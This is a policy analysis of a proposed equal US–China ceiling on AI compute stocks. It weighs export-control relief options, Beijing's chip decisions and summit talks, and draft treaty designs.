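In that case, easing the HBM controls might add nothing to the stock that a cap counts. The 950PR and the 950DT have the same logic dies, so if logic were the limit, each imported set of stacks would turn a 950PR into a 950DT with the same peak speed. Each chip would gain 2.4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, but China's total H100e would not rise. Every million stacks would add as much bandwidth as about 143,000 H100s have, which would be valuable to companies serving models to users. Beijing could therefore want HBM even if it had already reached the cap.

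If Huawei had dies waiting for memory, imported stacks could probably yield the first extra chips within a few months. Epoch AI's five-month lag starts with a blank memory wafer, and an imported stack has already been through most of the production steps.

Washington could halt HBM sales as easily as H200 sales, but a halt achieves little once Huawei has stockpiled memory. After the last ban, Huawei was still building accelerators in 2026 with HBM that Samsung shipped in 2024. Monthly licences sized to Huawei's chip output would keep it from building another reserve. Washington would need to know that output, but an inspector could check it against the number of HBM stacks sold, since every 950DT uses four.

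Easing the controls would do little to help China learn to make HBM. It might slow CXMT down, because Chinese designers would probably prefer SK Hynix's stacks to domestic ones that run slower and fail more often. China would then have more compute during the agreement, but if the sales stopped, its memory industry would be weaker than if the controls had stayed in place.

The main American objection is that HBM sales would strengthen Huawei, whereas H200 sales at least strengthen Nvidia. BIS introduced the control to limit China's ability to make advanced chips, and memory is where that ability is weakest. Most of the revenue would also go to South Korean companies. The reply is that the gain would be modest and easy to control. China would get less compute from this memory than from the same memory in finished American chips, where a million stacks is enough for about 167,000 H200s, at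 six each. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the world's advanced HBM, so Washington would need to track shipments from only three companies.

### Chipmaking tools

Easing the tool controls would add almost no compute at first. A toolmaker has to build and ship the machine, the factory has to install it and align it with the rest of the line, and engineers have to raise the yield. After that, a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator.

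Recent Chinese purchases suggest that the whole process takes about two years. CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024 and began mass-producing HBM3E around November 2026. Huawei also bought heavily in 2024, but one factory linked to it was still used for research and pilot lines in February 2026. Both companies were learning difficult processes as well as installing machines, so SMIC could be faster in a factory where it already makes 7 nm chips. A company that had to construct a building first would be slower.

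Suppose an agreement started in January 2027 and let SMIC buy five more DUV immersion scanners. If ASML took a year to deliver them and SMIC took six months to get them running, the first new wafers would start in July 2028 and the first accelerators would appear around December.

ASML rates such scanners at about 275 wafers an hour. At half that speed, to allow for downtime and difficult layers, each would make about 100,000 exposures a month. If a dense process needs 50 exposures per wafer, the sum is:

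- 5 scanners × 100,000 exposures ÷ 50 per wafer = 10,000 wafers a month
- 10,000 wafers a month × 12 months × 50 working Ascend 950 dies = 6 million dies a year
- 6 million dies ÷ 2 per chip × 0.8 = 2.4 million working chips, or about 1.2 million H100e a year

That is more than all of China made in 2026. The estimate assumes that SMIC also gets enough etching and deposition machines to match the scanners, and that there is enough memory for 2.4 million chips, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. If output rose steadily through 2029, the scanners would contribute about 600,000 H100e before a three-year agreement ended.

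Most of the benefit would come afterwards. By the end of 2032, the five scanners could have made 4.2 million H100e. Of two million H200s delivered in 2027, about 1.5 million would remain by then. A scanner can run for decades with parts and maintenance, and the engineers who learned to use it would stay in China. If the agreement collapsed, the factory could keep making chips without a cap.

Washington would keep some influence through servicing, since SMIC's yields would probably fall soon after ASML stopped sending engineers and parts. But this influence weakens as Chinese companies learn to make the parts, and it depends on the Dutch and Japanese governments.

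US critics of tool sales have the strongest case in this dispute. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes the limits on the quality and quantity of China's chips largely to American and allied tool controls. It calculates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, the company would produce less than half of Nvidia's compute. Selling China better tools would shrink that gap in a way Washington couldn't reverse. It would also loosen the rule Phillips-Robins and Tan propose for finished chips, because American companies could sell better chips as China's improved.

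Supporters of sales reply that bans cost ASML and other toolmakers a large share of their revenue and give Chinese companies a reason to replace them. This argument is stronger for etching and deposition tools than for lithography, where Chinese toolmakers have much further to go. A negotiator could offer spare parts and servicing for machines already in China. That would protect existing output without adding capacity, and Washington could withdraw it. If Congress passes the MATCH Act, the president would have to go back to Congress before promising even that.

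### Remote use

The November 2026 rule ended unlicensed large-scale rental of advanced Nvidia chips abroad. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* described the practice as legal when BIS's enforcement arm began reviewing it in the summer.

The rule threatens a large part of China's compute. China rents an estimated 23 percent of its compute abroad in 2026, and that share could have reached 32 percent in 2027, according to Institute for Progress figures in Garcia Herrero (2026), *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*. If China has 4 million H100e at home in 2026 and would have 5 million a year later, those shares imply about 1.2 million abroad in 2026 and 2.4 million in 2027. The lost growth, about 1.2 million, equals everything China's factories would make in 2027 on the middle path. This estimate is rough because the Institute may count the domestic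 stock differently. By ChinaTalk's figures, the rented share was 37 percent at the end of 2025.

Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months and expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). The new limits could also delay Z.AI's next flagship model, with about 3 trillion parameters, until 2027.

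The Moonshot figure is the best available evidence of what remote access is worth, though it is an estimate by unnamed people and covers only a complete cut-off. Z.AI's delay is harder to interpret. The model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In November, Z.AI also released a smaller model that it says matches systems three or four times its size, so laboratories can make up for some of the missing compute.

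Relaxing this control would take effect fastest, because the data centres and chips already exist. If Washington withdrew the rule, Chinese companies could resume renting within days wherever chips were free. But Asian data centres have been looking for American customers to fill the space (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). The rental price of an Nvidia B300 fell by only 7 percent between the end of October and late November, to $7.19 an hour, which suggests that other customers are taking up much of the capacity. The longer the rule lasts, the less capacity will be available to Chinese companies if it is withdrawn.

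Washington can also withdraw this access faster than any other kind of relief. The November rule took effect three days after BIS filed it, and even existing services got only 90 days' grace. If Washington ended the access again, China would keep the models it had trained and the experience of training them, but no hardware.

The main argument against allowing rental is that a model trained in Johor is as capable as one trained in Shanghai. Supporters of rental can answer that the US government can monitor and control chips more easily in a third country than in China, and that the ban hurts friendly countries. Garcia Herrero counts $48 billion of syndicated loans to data centres in Southeast Asia since 2023, nearly a third of it from the region's own banks. American private equity firms own four of the ten largest operators there.

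Under a cap, rented compute would be hard to count without help from the cloud companies. Garcia Herrero estimates that China-linked companies own or rent 32 percent of live data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, or 63 percent if every unknown tenant is Chinese. BIS could solve much of this problem by granting licences on condition that operators report how much compute each Chinese customer uses. Washington could then subtract the running total from China's allowance, if the treaty counted compute by user. American negotiators would have good reason to refuse a treaty that counted by location.

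### The options compared

The table assumes a three-year agreement that starts in January 2027. The amounts are not forecasts of what Washington would offer.

| Relief | Compute added in three years | First extra compute | What Washington could withdraw | What stays in China | Counting it under a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | 2 million H100e, at the most the volume rule could allow | Weeks | Future deliveries and repairs | The chips, which slowly fail | Easy for legal sales |
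| HBM | 100,000 H100e per million stacks, if logic dies are available | A few months | Future deliveries | Accelerators and any stockpile | Sales are easy to count, stockpiles harder |
| Chipmaking tools | 600,000 H100e from five scanners, then 1.2 million a year | About two years | Future machines, parts and servicing | Working factories and trained engineers | Machines are easy to count, their output is hard |
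| Remote use | 1.2 million H100e at once, perhaps twice that by the end of 2027 | Days | Nearly all of it | Trained models | Hard unless operators report their customers |

Washington and Beijing would rank these kinds of relief in nearly opposite orders if both feared that the agreement might fail. American negotiators would prefer to offer remote use, since it puts no hardware in China. Chinese negotiators would want tools, and would see rented chips as compute that Washington could switch off in a crisis. Finished chips fall between the two, because China would keep those already delivered but depend on Washington for more.

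The amounts also can't just be summed. Tools and HBM would add more together than separately, because SMIC's extra dies would need memory and imported memory would need dies. Two million H200s could make both less urgent. Those H200s would also use half the headroom under the 8 million ceiling, leaving Huawei less room to sell its own chips at home.

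## What Beijing has asked for and what it has refused

China's government appears to have taken no public position on an equal compute ceiling. Its officials often discuss AI safety and US chip controls, but none seems to have said whether China would accept a limit on its stock of chips. The best guide to how Beijing would value headroom is therefore how it has responded when Washington has offered or withheld chips, parts and software since 2025.

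### Design software and memory

Beijing's clearest success came in June 2025, over electronic design automation (EDA), the software engineers use to lay out a chip's circuits. Washington had recently restricted EDA sales to China, while China had limited its exports of rare earth magnets, which disrupted carmakers' supplies from April to June. Chinese negotiators insisted that the software controls be removed, according to the risk intelligence company RANE, and the White House lifted them before mid-July.

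In August, Beijing wanted the US to ease its export controls on HBM as part of a trade deal, before a possible summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. Chinese officials told this to experts in Washington, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Reuters' *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal*. China argued that the controls make it harder for domestic firms to build their own AI chips, according to Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025). One insider told the Financial Times that easing them "would be a gift to Huawei and SMIC".

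The sources for the HBM request are unnamed, and raising it with experts is a way to float the idea without making a formal demand. But the request made sense at the time, because Huawei was relying on memory that Samsung had shipped in 2024 and CXMT was more than a year away from mass production. Washington kept the control in place. Beijing may want foreign HBM a little less now that CXMT is producing its own, but CXMT's yields are perhaps 25 to 40 percent, so Beijing still has good reason to ask.

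RANE expected Beijing to press next for looser controls on chipmaking tools, which would help China's factories most in the long run. There seems to be no firm report of such a request.

### The H20 and the H200

Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and agreed in July to license them again. By mid-August, Nvidia had agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. Around the same time, RANE reports, Chinese regulators wrote to leading companies asking why they used a "less advanced" chip instead of a Chinese one. They also ordered the companies not to use H20s for government or national security work. The regulators' description was only partly right, because the H20 was slower at arithmetic than Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C but had better memory bandwidth. Chinese companies had bought about a million H20s in 2024, more than twice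 as many as 910Bs.

By the autumn, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, had again told companies not to buy Nvidia chips, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*.

The H200, which Trump offered in December 2025, is nearly seven times as fast as the H20, but it came on worse terms. Washington wanted 25 percent of the revenue, and the rules BIS issued in January required the chips to pass through the United States for testing. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, cited reports that Chinese authorities would limit purchases and exclude the chips from domestic subsidy programmes.

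By late May 2026, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but Nvidia had delivered none. Trump said China had not approved the purchases "because they chose not to" and that it wanted to develop its own chips. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) countered that Americans were blaming Chinese buyers for delays that US licensing conditions and security reviews had helped cause.

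Later events support Trump's version better. In July, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. Beijing wanted them to use Chinese processors first for inference (running finished models). A Reuters story on AsiaOne attributes this account to The Information. Buyers therefore needed Chinese permission as well as an American licence. Several large internet companies eventually got about 10,000 chips each, while hundreds of thousands waited in Hong Kong.

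Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China by mid-November and that its guidance to investors included no more licensed sales. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) interprets this as Nvidia choosing to give up the business rather than risk frustrating Washington further, but also reports that China had already been refusing most deliveries. A lack of H200 imports from mid-November on is therefore weaker evidence of what Beijing wants.

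### Support for Chinese chips

Beijing was spending heavily to replace Nvidia's chips while it held them back. In testimony to Congress in April, Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. China's latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through US-led controls, especially in semiconductors. The government supports toolmakers such as SiCarrier, AMEC, Naura and SMEE. SMIC has begun testing China's first immersion DUV scanner, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, although Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

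The state planning agency repeated the commitment in August 2026, when Li Chao, one of its officials, said China would step up efforts to achieve decisive breakthroughs in key chip technologies across the supply chain (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*).

Nvidia held at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese chips took 41 percent of it in 2025. Shortages of Nvidia chips caused much of that shift, so the 41 percent share is weak evidence that buyers prefer Chinese hardware.

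China had ambitious plans for its chip industry as early as 2014, but Chan argues that US controls made self-sufficiency urgent, beginning when the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC. Given that history, Beijing could reasonably use any relief to make itself harder to cut off again, and HBM and EDA software would help with that much more than H200s would.

Chan also says Chinese policymakers care less about building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities, than about spreading AI through factories, hospitals and public services. If he is right, Beijing needs many chips for inference and relatively few of the huge training clusters where Nvidia's chips have the biggest advantage.

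### Other explanations for the refusals

Beijing pressed for EDA software and HBM, which help Chinese companies make accelerators, and resisted two finished accelerators that compete with theirs. The simplest explanation is that it wants inputs for its own chips more than it wants American chips. But there are only two requests and two refusals to go on, and other motives could explain them.

Beijing may be bargaining. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, thinks China sees American interest in AI talks as a chance to extract concessions, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. This is hard to test, because Beijing would behave the same way whether it was holding out for HBM or simply preferred it. The difference would show only if Washington made clear that no HBM was coming, since a government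 that was bargaining would then take the H200s.

The evidence so far is slightly against the view that Beijing's refusals are purely a bargaining tactic. Washington has kept the HBM control for 16 months since the reported request, and Beijing still hasn't approved large H200 imports. Beijing's attitude also changed little when the offer went from the H20 to the H200, which is nearly seven times as fast, though the H200's worse terms might explain that.

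There is more official support for the fear of backdoors, hidden features that would let an outsider spy on a chip or disable it. RANE reports that Chinese authorities warned of national security problems with the H20. The Fudan researchers say that the American testing requirement heightened concerns about tampering.

Yet Beijing's restrictions are much broader than they would need to be to prevent spying. A government worried about spying could keep Nvidia chips out of ministries and military laboratories and let ByteDance buy as many as it liked. In October 2026, a university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s, according to procurement records described in AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). The purchase was small, and the university may have acted on its own, but it would be odd for such a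 university to buy the chips if Beijing seriously believes they contain backdoors.

Fear of being cut off explains more. Between April and July 2025, Washington stopped H20 sales and then allowed them again. The Fudan researchers say China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supply chains it sees as unstable or insecure. This fear fits the simplest explanation well, since a country that expects interruptions would rather import what helps it make chips than the chips themselves.

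Beijing probably also wants to protect Huawei. RANE attributes the H20 warnings more to Beijing's wish to strengthen domestic chipmakers than to any intent to block American technology. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told reporters something similar about the H200, saying he thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

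Huawei already sells every AI chip it can make, so an H200 delivered today takes no sale from it. The protection must therefore be aimed at later years, and mostly at software. Programmers who keep writing for Nvidia's chips will want them again, while those who have to work with Ascend chips will find and fix the problems in Huawei's software tools. American officials want to sell H200s for the same reason, to keep Chinese programmers on Nvidia's chips. Another essay from Fudan University argues that US policy has moved from denying China technology towards contesting dominance of the global AI ecosystem. A reader who accepts that would see an H200 licence as part of the contest.

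The rule that companies should use Chinese chips first for inference is also consistent with protecting Chinese chipmakers. Huawei is weakest in training, and Beijing let in small numbers of H200s for that purpose. If Huawei's 950DT proves good for training in 2027, Beijing may see even less need for H200s.

Protection doesn't fully explain Beijing's choices, however. A government that shielded every domestic producer from competition would hardly have asked for SK Hynix's memory. When Beijing made that request in August 2025, it didn't threaten CXMT's sales because CXMT had no HBM to sell, but the same request now would.

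Disagreement inside China explains some of the inconsistency in Beijing's position. The cyberspace regulator told companies not to buy, other officials later offered limited permission, and chips kept arriving in small lots, some of them through intermediaries. The split between officials and companies is well documented. A split between ministries is plausible but much harder to show, because the industry ministry and the state planning agency did not respond when AsiaOne asked them about H200 imports.

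Chinese companies want more Nvidia hardware than Beijing lets them have, and they are willing to pay high prices for it. At the end of October 2026, a seller in mainland China offered a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, about three times its price a year earlier. That is around $106,000 per chip, including the rest of the server, while a licensed H200 might cost $25,000. The weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance ordered have a combined list price above $35 billion. If those cards add up to about 330,000 H100e, the companies are paying about $106,000 per H100e, though the H100e measure doesn't count the memory they get.

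Those orders also suggest that Beijing's aversion to American chips is limited. There are no reports that it tried to block the RTX cards, which need no American licence and don't have to go through US testing. Beijing seems to prefer inputs to finished chips without rejecting finished chips outright.

Refusing H200s has also done China fairly little harm until now. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and it cites a lawyer who thinks some of that training may have happened in data centres abroad. The November rule on remote use blocks much of this access, though existing data centres have a grace period until February 2027. If Chinese laboratories then start to fall behind, Beijing could decide to accept H200s. Its choices in the first half of 2027 will be better evidence of its preferences than what it did while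 companies could rent chips abroad freely.

As the H200 episode showed, American permission to sell chips doesn't guarantee that they will fill headroom under a compute cap, because both governments have to agree to each shipment. Beijing's reluctance might also depend on how high the cap is, since H200s would crowd out Huawei's chips under a low cap but not under one at the American level.

### What officials and scholars say about limits

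The closest thing to a Chinese answer on limits came in September 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay asking the industry to slow down. He wrote that a global slowdown would require cooperation with China, but he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Beijing was therefore responding to a proposal for restraint that offered no relief from export controls.

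Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, answered two days later that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). He also called for "open and inclusive development of AI" (Xinhua, 2026, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*). The commerce ministry was blunter and called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony" in AI (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

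Chinese technology policy commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei admits he needs China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Experts quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) went further, arguing that Americans who want a slowdown and those who oppose one share the aim of containing China. All of these comments appeared in the state-run Global Times, so they are better evidence of the official line than of the range of Chinese opinion.

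China is still concerned about the risks of AI. That same weekend, its minister of state security published an essay listing six principal dangers from AI, including threats to the security of the country's political system (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Some Chinese experts say that no winner of an AI race could escape the dangers and that the major powers should coordinate (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

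An equal ceiling would answer some of these complaints better than Amodei's proposal did, because it would end the American lead in compute instead of preserving it. Xiang's objection about widening the gap would be much weaker, but his objection to the chip restrictions would remain.

A more basic objection, which applies to any limit, is that development should come first. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a Hong Kong forum on 2 December that "Development is paramount". He said that regulation should make AI systems trustworthy without holding the technology back, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). Headroom softens this objection, because China could keep building for years before reaching a high ceiling. But the ceiling might eventually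 bind, and nothing Gao said suggests that he would accept that.

Chinese writers connect cooperation on AI safety with chips, though mostly without stating terms. The Fudan researchers call chips the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in their AI talks. They say China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" of purchases as a substitute for fair market access. But they expect phased technical negotiations rather than a single sweeping relaxation, which suggests they would settle for partial relief at first. They are research assistants at a university centre, so their view is informed comment, not policy.

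The official position on chip exports is more general. On 12 November 2026, asked about the university's H200 purchase, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China firmly opposes Washington's overstretching the concept of national security and its discriminatory lists. Her reply, as printed in Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026), contains no specific demand.

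Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, thinks the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts its access to the best compute. China has so far been willing to talk with every control in place. But talks require little of China, while a cap would require it to declare its chip stock, including smuggled chips, and probably to admit inspectors to its data centres. Its willingness to talk is therefore poor evidence that it would sign a cap with the controls still in place.

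### Chips at the three summits

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed to talk about AI but announced no chip agreement in May or September.

In May, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said export controls were "not a major topic of discussion". Trump first said the issue had not come up, then said that it had and that "something could happen on that". The two governments did agree to start an official dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its purpose was to keep powerful models from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals, a very different aim from limiting what either state may hold.

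According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said the two sides agreed at the September summit to discuss AI's risks and benefits, meet again by November and set up a channel for serious incidents. His account of the outcomes does not mention chips. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

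Officials said the November talks on AI were about guardrails and human control. The US rule on remote use took effect the same month.

The two governments have thus discussed chips and AI safety separately, but the same officials could link the two. According to the Fudan researchers, Bessent led the American side in the economic negotiations and was also its representative for the AI dialogue. In 2025, Beijing raised HBM and EDA software in trade talks, where it could offer rare earths in return. It has made no comparable public request in the AI dialogue, where a compute cap would presumably come up.

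## Is headroom worth having without relief?

China is already free to build as much AI compute as it can. A ceiling with headroom would restrict that freedom without adding any chips, so China could fill the same headroom just as fast without signing. Beijing's reason to sign must therefore come from what the United States gives up under the same ceiling, or from relief from export controls that Washington adds to the deal. People disagree about whether American restraint would be enough by itself.

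### The case for insisting on relief

The shortest argument for bundling has two premises:

- Permission to do something is worth nothing to a country that can't do it, or that could do it anyway.
- While US controls stay, China can't fill most of its headroom under a high ceiling, and it doesn't need a treaty to fill the rest.

It follows that headroom without relief is worth nothing to China.

The second premise is roughly right. On the middle path, China's factories would in three years fill 36 percent of the headroom under a ceiling of 20 million H100e, and 18 percent under a ceiling at the American level. But the argument ignores other proposals negotiators might make. Some people who want an agreement would allow no headroom. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* suggests starting with a ban on building new compute and chip factories, and a participant in a discussion hosted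 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers heavy restrictions on the supply of compute. A freeze at today's stocks would fix the American lead at about nine to one. Headroom is better for China than a freeze, even if China fills only a third of that headroom.

Beijing also has to consider how signing would look. Chinese officials say the controls abuse the idea of national security. If China accepted a limit on its compute while the controls remained, Washington could present them as enforcing a limit China had agreed to. The Dutch and Japanese governments would then find it harder to resist American pressure for tighter rules. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls were always about access to compute for advanced AI, not semiconductors themselves. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which is critical of the controls, traces them to a policy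 of slowing China down. On either account, China would be endorsing the purpose of the controls if it accepted a compute ceiling.

Careful drafting could meet most of this objection. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provides that nothing in it confirms or cancels any country's territorial claims, and a cap could have a similar clause on export controls. A high ceiling might even help Beijing's case, because Washington would struggle to explain why 8 million H100e was a danger after agreeing in writing that China may hold 20 million.

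Inspection is a bigger problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shows what counting chips could involve. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100e (about $500,000 worth of chips) into declared facilities. It would update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

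China would reveal more under such rules than the United States would. Outsiders can estimate the American stock fairly well from company reports, but estimates of China's compute range from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e. An honest register would resolve that uncertainty and could help US prosecutors find out who sold the smuggled chips. If inspection is a greater burden on China than on the United States, and headroom gives China nothing in return, Beijing should ask for relief.

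The financial cost would be small. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with AI Futures Project head Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the initial hardware for verification in the single-digit billions of dollars. Verification would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. As for secrecy, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted thirteen years of inspections at former missile plants under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Neither paid the other for access, because each wanted proof that the other's missiles were gone. China would likewise get to count American chips, and the treaty could bar both governments from using the registers to enforce export controls. Beijing does need something in return for admitting inspectors, and that could be a limit on American compute.

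### What American restraint is worth

Suppose China holds 1 million H100e and the United States 10 million. China makes 500,000 a year and gets no relief, while the American stock would double every year without a cap. Suppose also that no chips wear out. The table shows each country's stock at the end of a three-year agreement under several possible ceilings, each the same for both countries.

| Equal ceiling | China's headroom | US after three years | China after three years | Ratio |
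|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | no limit | 80 million | 2.5 million | 32 to 1 |
| 12 million | 11 million | 12 million | 2.5 million | 4.8 to 1 |
| 25 million | 24 million | 25 million | 2.5 million | 10 to 1 |
| 60 million | 59 million | 60 million | 2.5 million | 24 to 1 |
| 100 million | 99 million | 80 million | 2.5 million | 32 to 1 |

Under a ceiling of 12 million, China fills only 14 percent of its headroom, yet the American lead falls by half. Under a ceiling of 100 million, the United States never reaches the limit, so its lead grows exactly as it would have without an agreement, and China gains nothing by accepting inspectors. A ceiling of 60 million slows the United States somewhat, but China still ends up further behind than it began.

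If the United States fills its allowance, the ratio improves for China whenever

ceiling < starting ratio × China's stock at the end

In the example, that is 10 × 2.5 million, or 25 million. The same calculation with estimates for the end of 2026 (36 million H100e in the United States, 4 million in China) gives a threshold of about 88 million on the middle path and 57 million on the low path. A ceiling at the American stock of 36 million is far below both. It would cut the American lead from 9:1 to 3.7:1 on the middle path, and to 5.7:1 even if Chinese output never grew.

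Under the 12 million ceiling, the gap in chips grows slightly, from 9 million to 9.5 million, while the ratio falls by about half, from ten-to-one to 4.8-to-one. Which matters more depends on how a country benefits from compute. Forethought reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute would make a runaway cycle of AI systems improving AI go about five times as fast. If the same relation held between two countries, the ratio would be the better measure, because a ten-to-one lead would let the United States improve AI about five times as fast as China, and a 4.8-to-one lead only about three times as fast.

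The relative-gains argument therefore works only if the ceiling is low enough to slow the United States. An American negotiator who wouldn't accept much of a slowdown would push for a ceiling like those in the bottom two rows, and Beijing would then be right to insist on relief.

It also requires Beijing to believe that falling behind in AI is dangerous. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that Beijing believes this. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and lists industries where China is ahead, such as batteries, electric cars and industrial robots. It argues that a rising power with that record is unlikely to accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid a defeat it doesn't expect. A member of the AI Futures Project conceded in reply that the case for China wanting a deal would be much weaker if China caught up or didn't see that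 a gap of a few months could be fatal. He added that whoever is behind generally has more reason to want a deal.

Timing is another difficulty. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that he regretted that little happens in his group's scenario before a deal with China, because strict domestic rules would make the deal likelier. But if the United States slowed down first, China would get its relative gain without admitting any inspectors. Kokotajlo's answer, in the 80,000 Hours interview, is that China would slow down too, because its progress depends largely on American progress. The United States could also make its restraint temporary and renew it only if China signed.

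### An option on later years, and equal standing

Headroom can be valuable to China even if China can't fill it today, because Chinese factories may do much better after 2028. A high ceiling works like a financial option, giving China the right but not the obligation to hold more chips. The table compares ceilings of 8 million and 20 million H100e for an agreement that starts in 2027, using the three paths for Chinese output and assuming no relief.

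| Output | China's stock after 3 years, under 8 million / 20 million | After 5 years, under 8 million / 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.3 / 6.3 million | 7.6 / 7.6 million |
| Middle | 8 / 9.8 million | 8 / 20 million |
| High | 8 / 19 million | 8 / 20 million |

If Beijing thought the three paths equally likely, the higher ceiling would be worth an average of 4.3 million H100e after three years and 8 million after five. On the low path, it would neither help nor hurt China.

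This comparison is with a lower ceiling. Compared with having no agreement, any ceiling can only hold China back, so headroom makes signing less restrictive but isn't a reason to sign. The United States could also take the option away. If Chinese output took off, it would have its strongest reason to leave the agreement just when the headroom had become useful. It could also stay in the agreement but tighten controls on chipmaking tools, pushing China back towards the low path.

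Equal terms might matter to Beijing for their own sake. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States, Britain and Japan battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan could not have matched American shipbuilding without limits, so the ratio arguably protected Japan, but many Japanese officers resented it as a mark of inferiority. Japan later demanded parity, failed to get it and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. An equal cap would spare Chinese leaders that grievance.

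Formal parity would be less flattering, however, if Washington kept treating Chinese buyers as a threat in its export rules. One naval treaty is also weak evidence. Equal terms would probably make an agreement easier for Beijing to defend at home, but they seem unlikely to persuade it to open its data centres.

### Two published designs

Neither Scher and colleagues' draft treaty nor the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, sets an equal ceiling on chip stocks, but both have to settle how China would get chips.

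Scher and colleagues would ban the largest training runs everywhere and let countries keep chips for running existing models. No party could sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment unless a joint technical body authorised and tracked the sale. Sales of finished chips between parties would have a presumption of approval, but the United States and China would both have to agree to any sale of chipmaking equipment, after weighing the risk that the buyer would divert the machines or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly because chips last only a few years, while a factory keeps making them. They worry most about a country that joins, builds up a chip industry and then withdraws.

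The draft offers China less relief than it appears to, because it regulates what parties may sell without obliging them to sell. The United States could keep its own licensing rules and still comply, and it could veto the technical body's decisions. Inspectors would monitor the factories that make high-bandwidth memory, but the limits on sales name only AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Under the draft's definitions, a memory stack sold by itself would probably count as an ordinary advanced chip, which parties may trade freely. Huawei could gain a lot from that, provided Washington also repealed its 2024 ban on exporting this memory to China.

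Two other clauses would affect Chinese headroom. One would let the United States and China jointly limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, leaving room for replacements and modest growth. A limit near the replacement rate would preserve the American lead, though China could refuse to agree to one. The other would require a country that wanted to leave to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. If China left, it would have to give up even what it had built itself. A government that had decided to leave seems unlikely to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that penalties didn't stop North Korea after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

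They list losing the American technological lead as one of their plan's drawbacks and accept it because they think a race to superintelligence could end in human extinction. An American government that didn't share that fear would have little reason to offer China the same terms.

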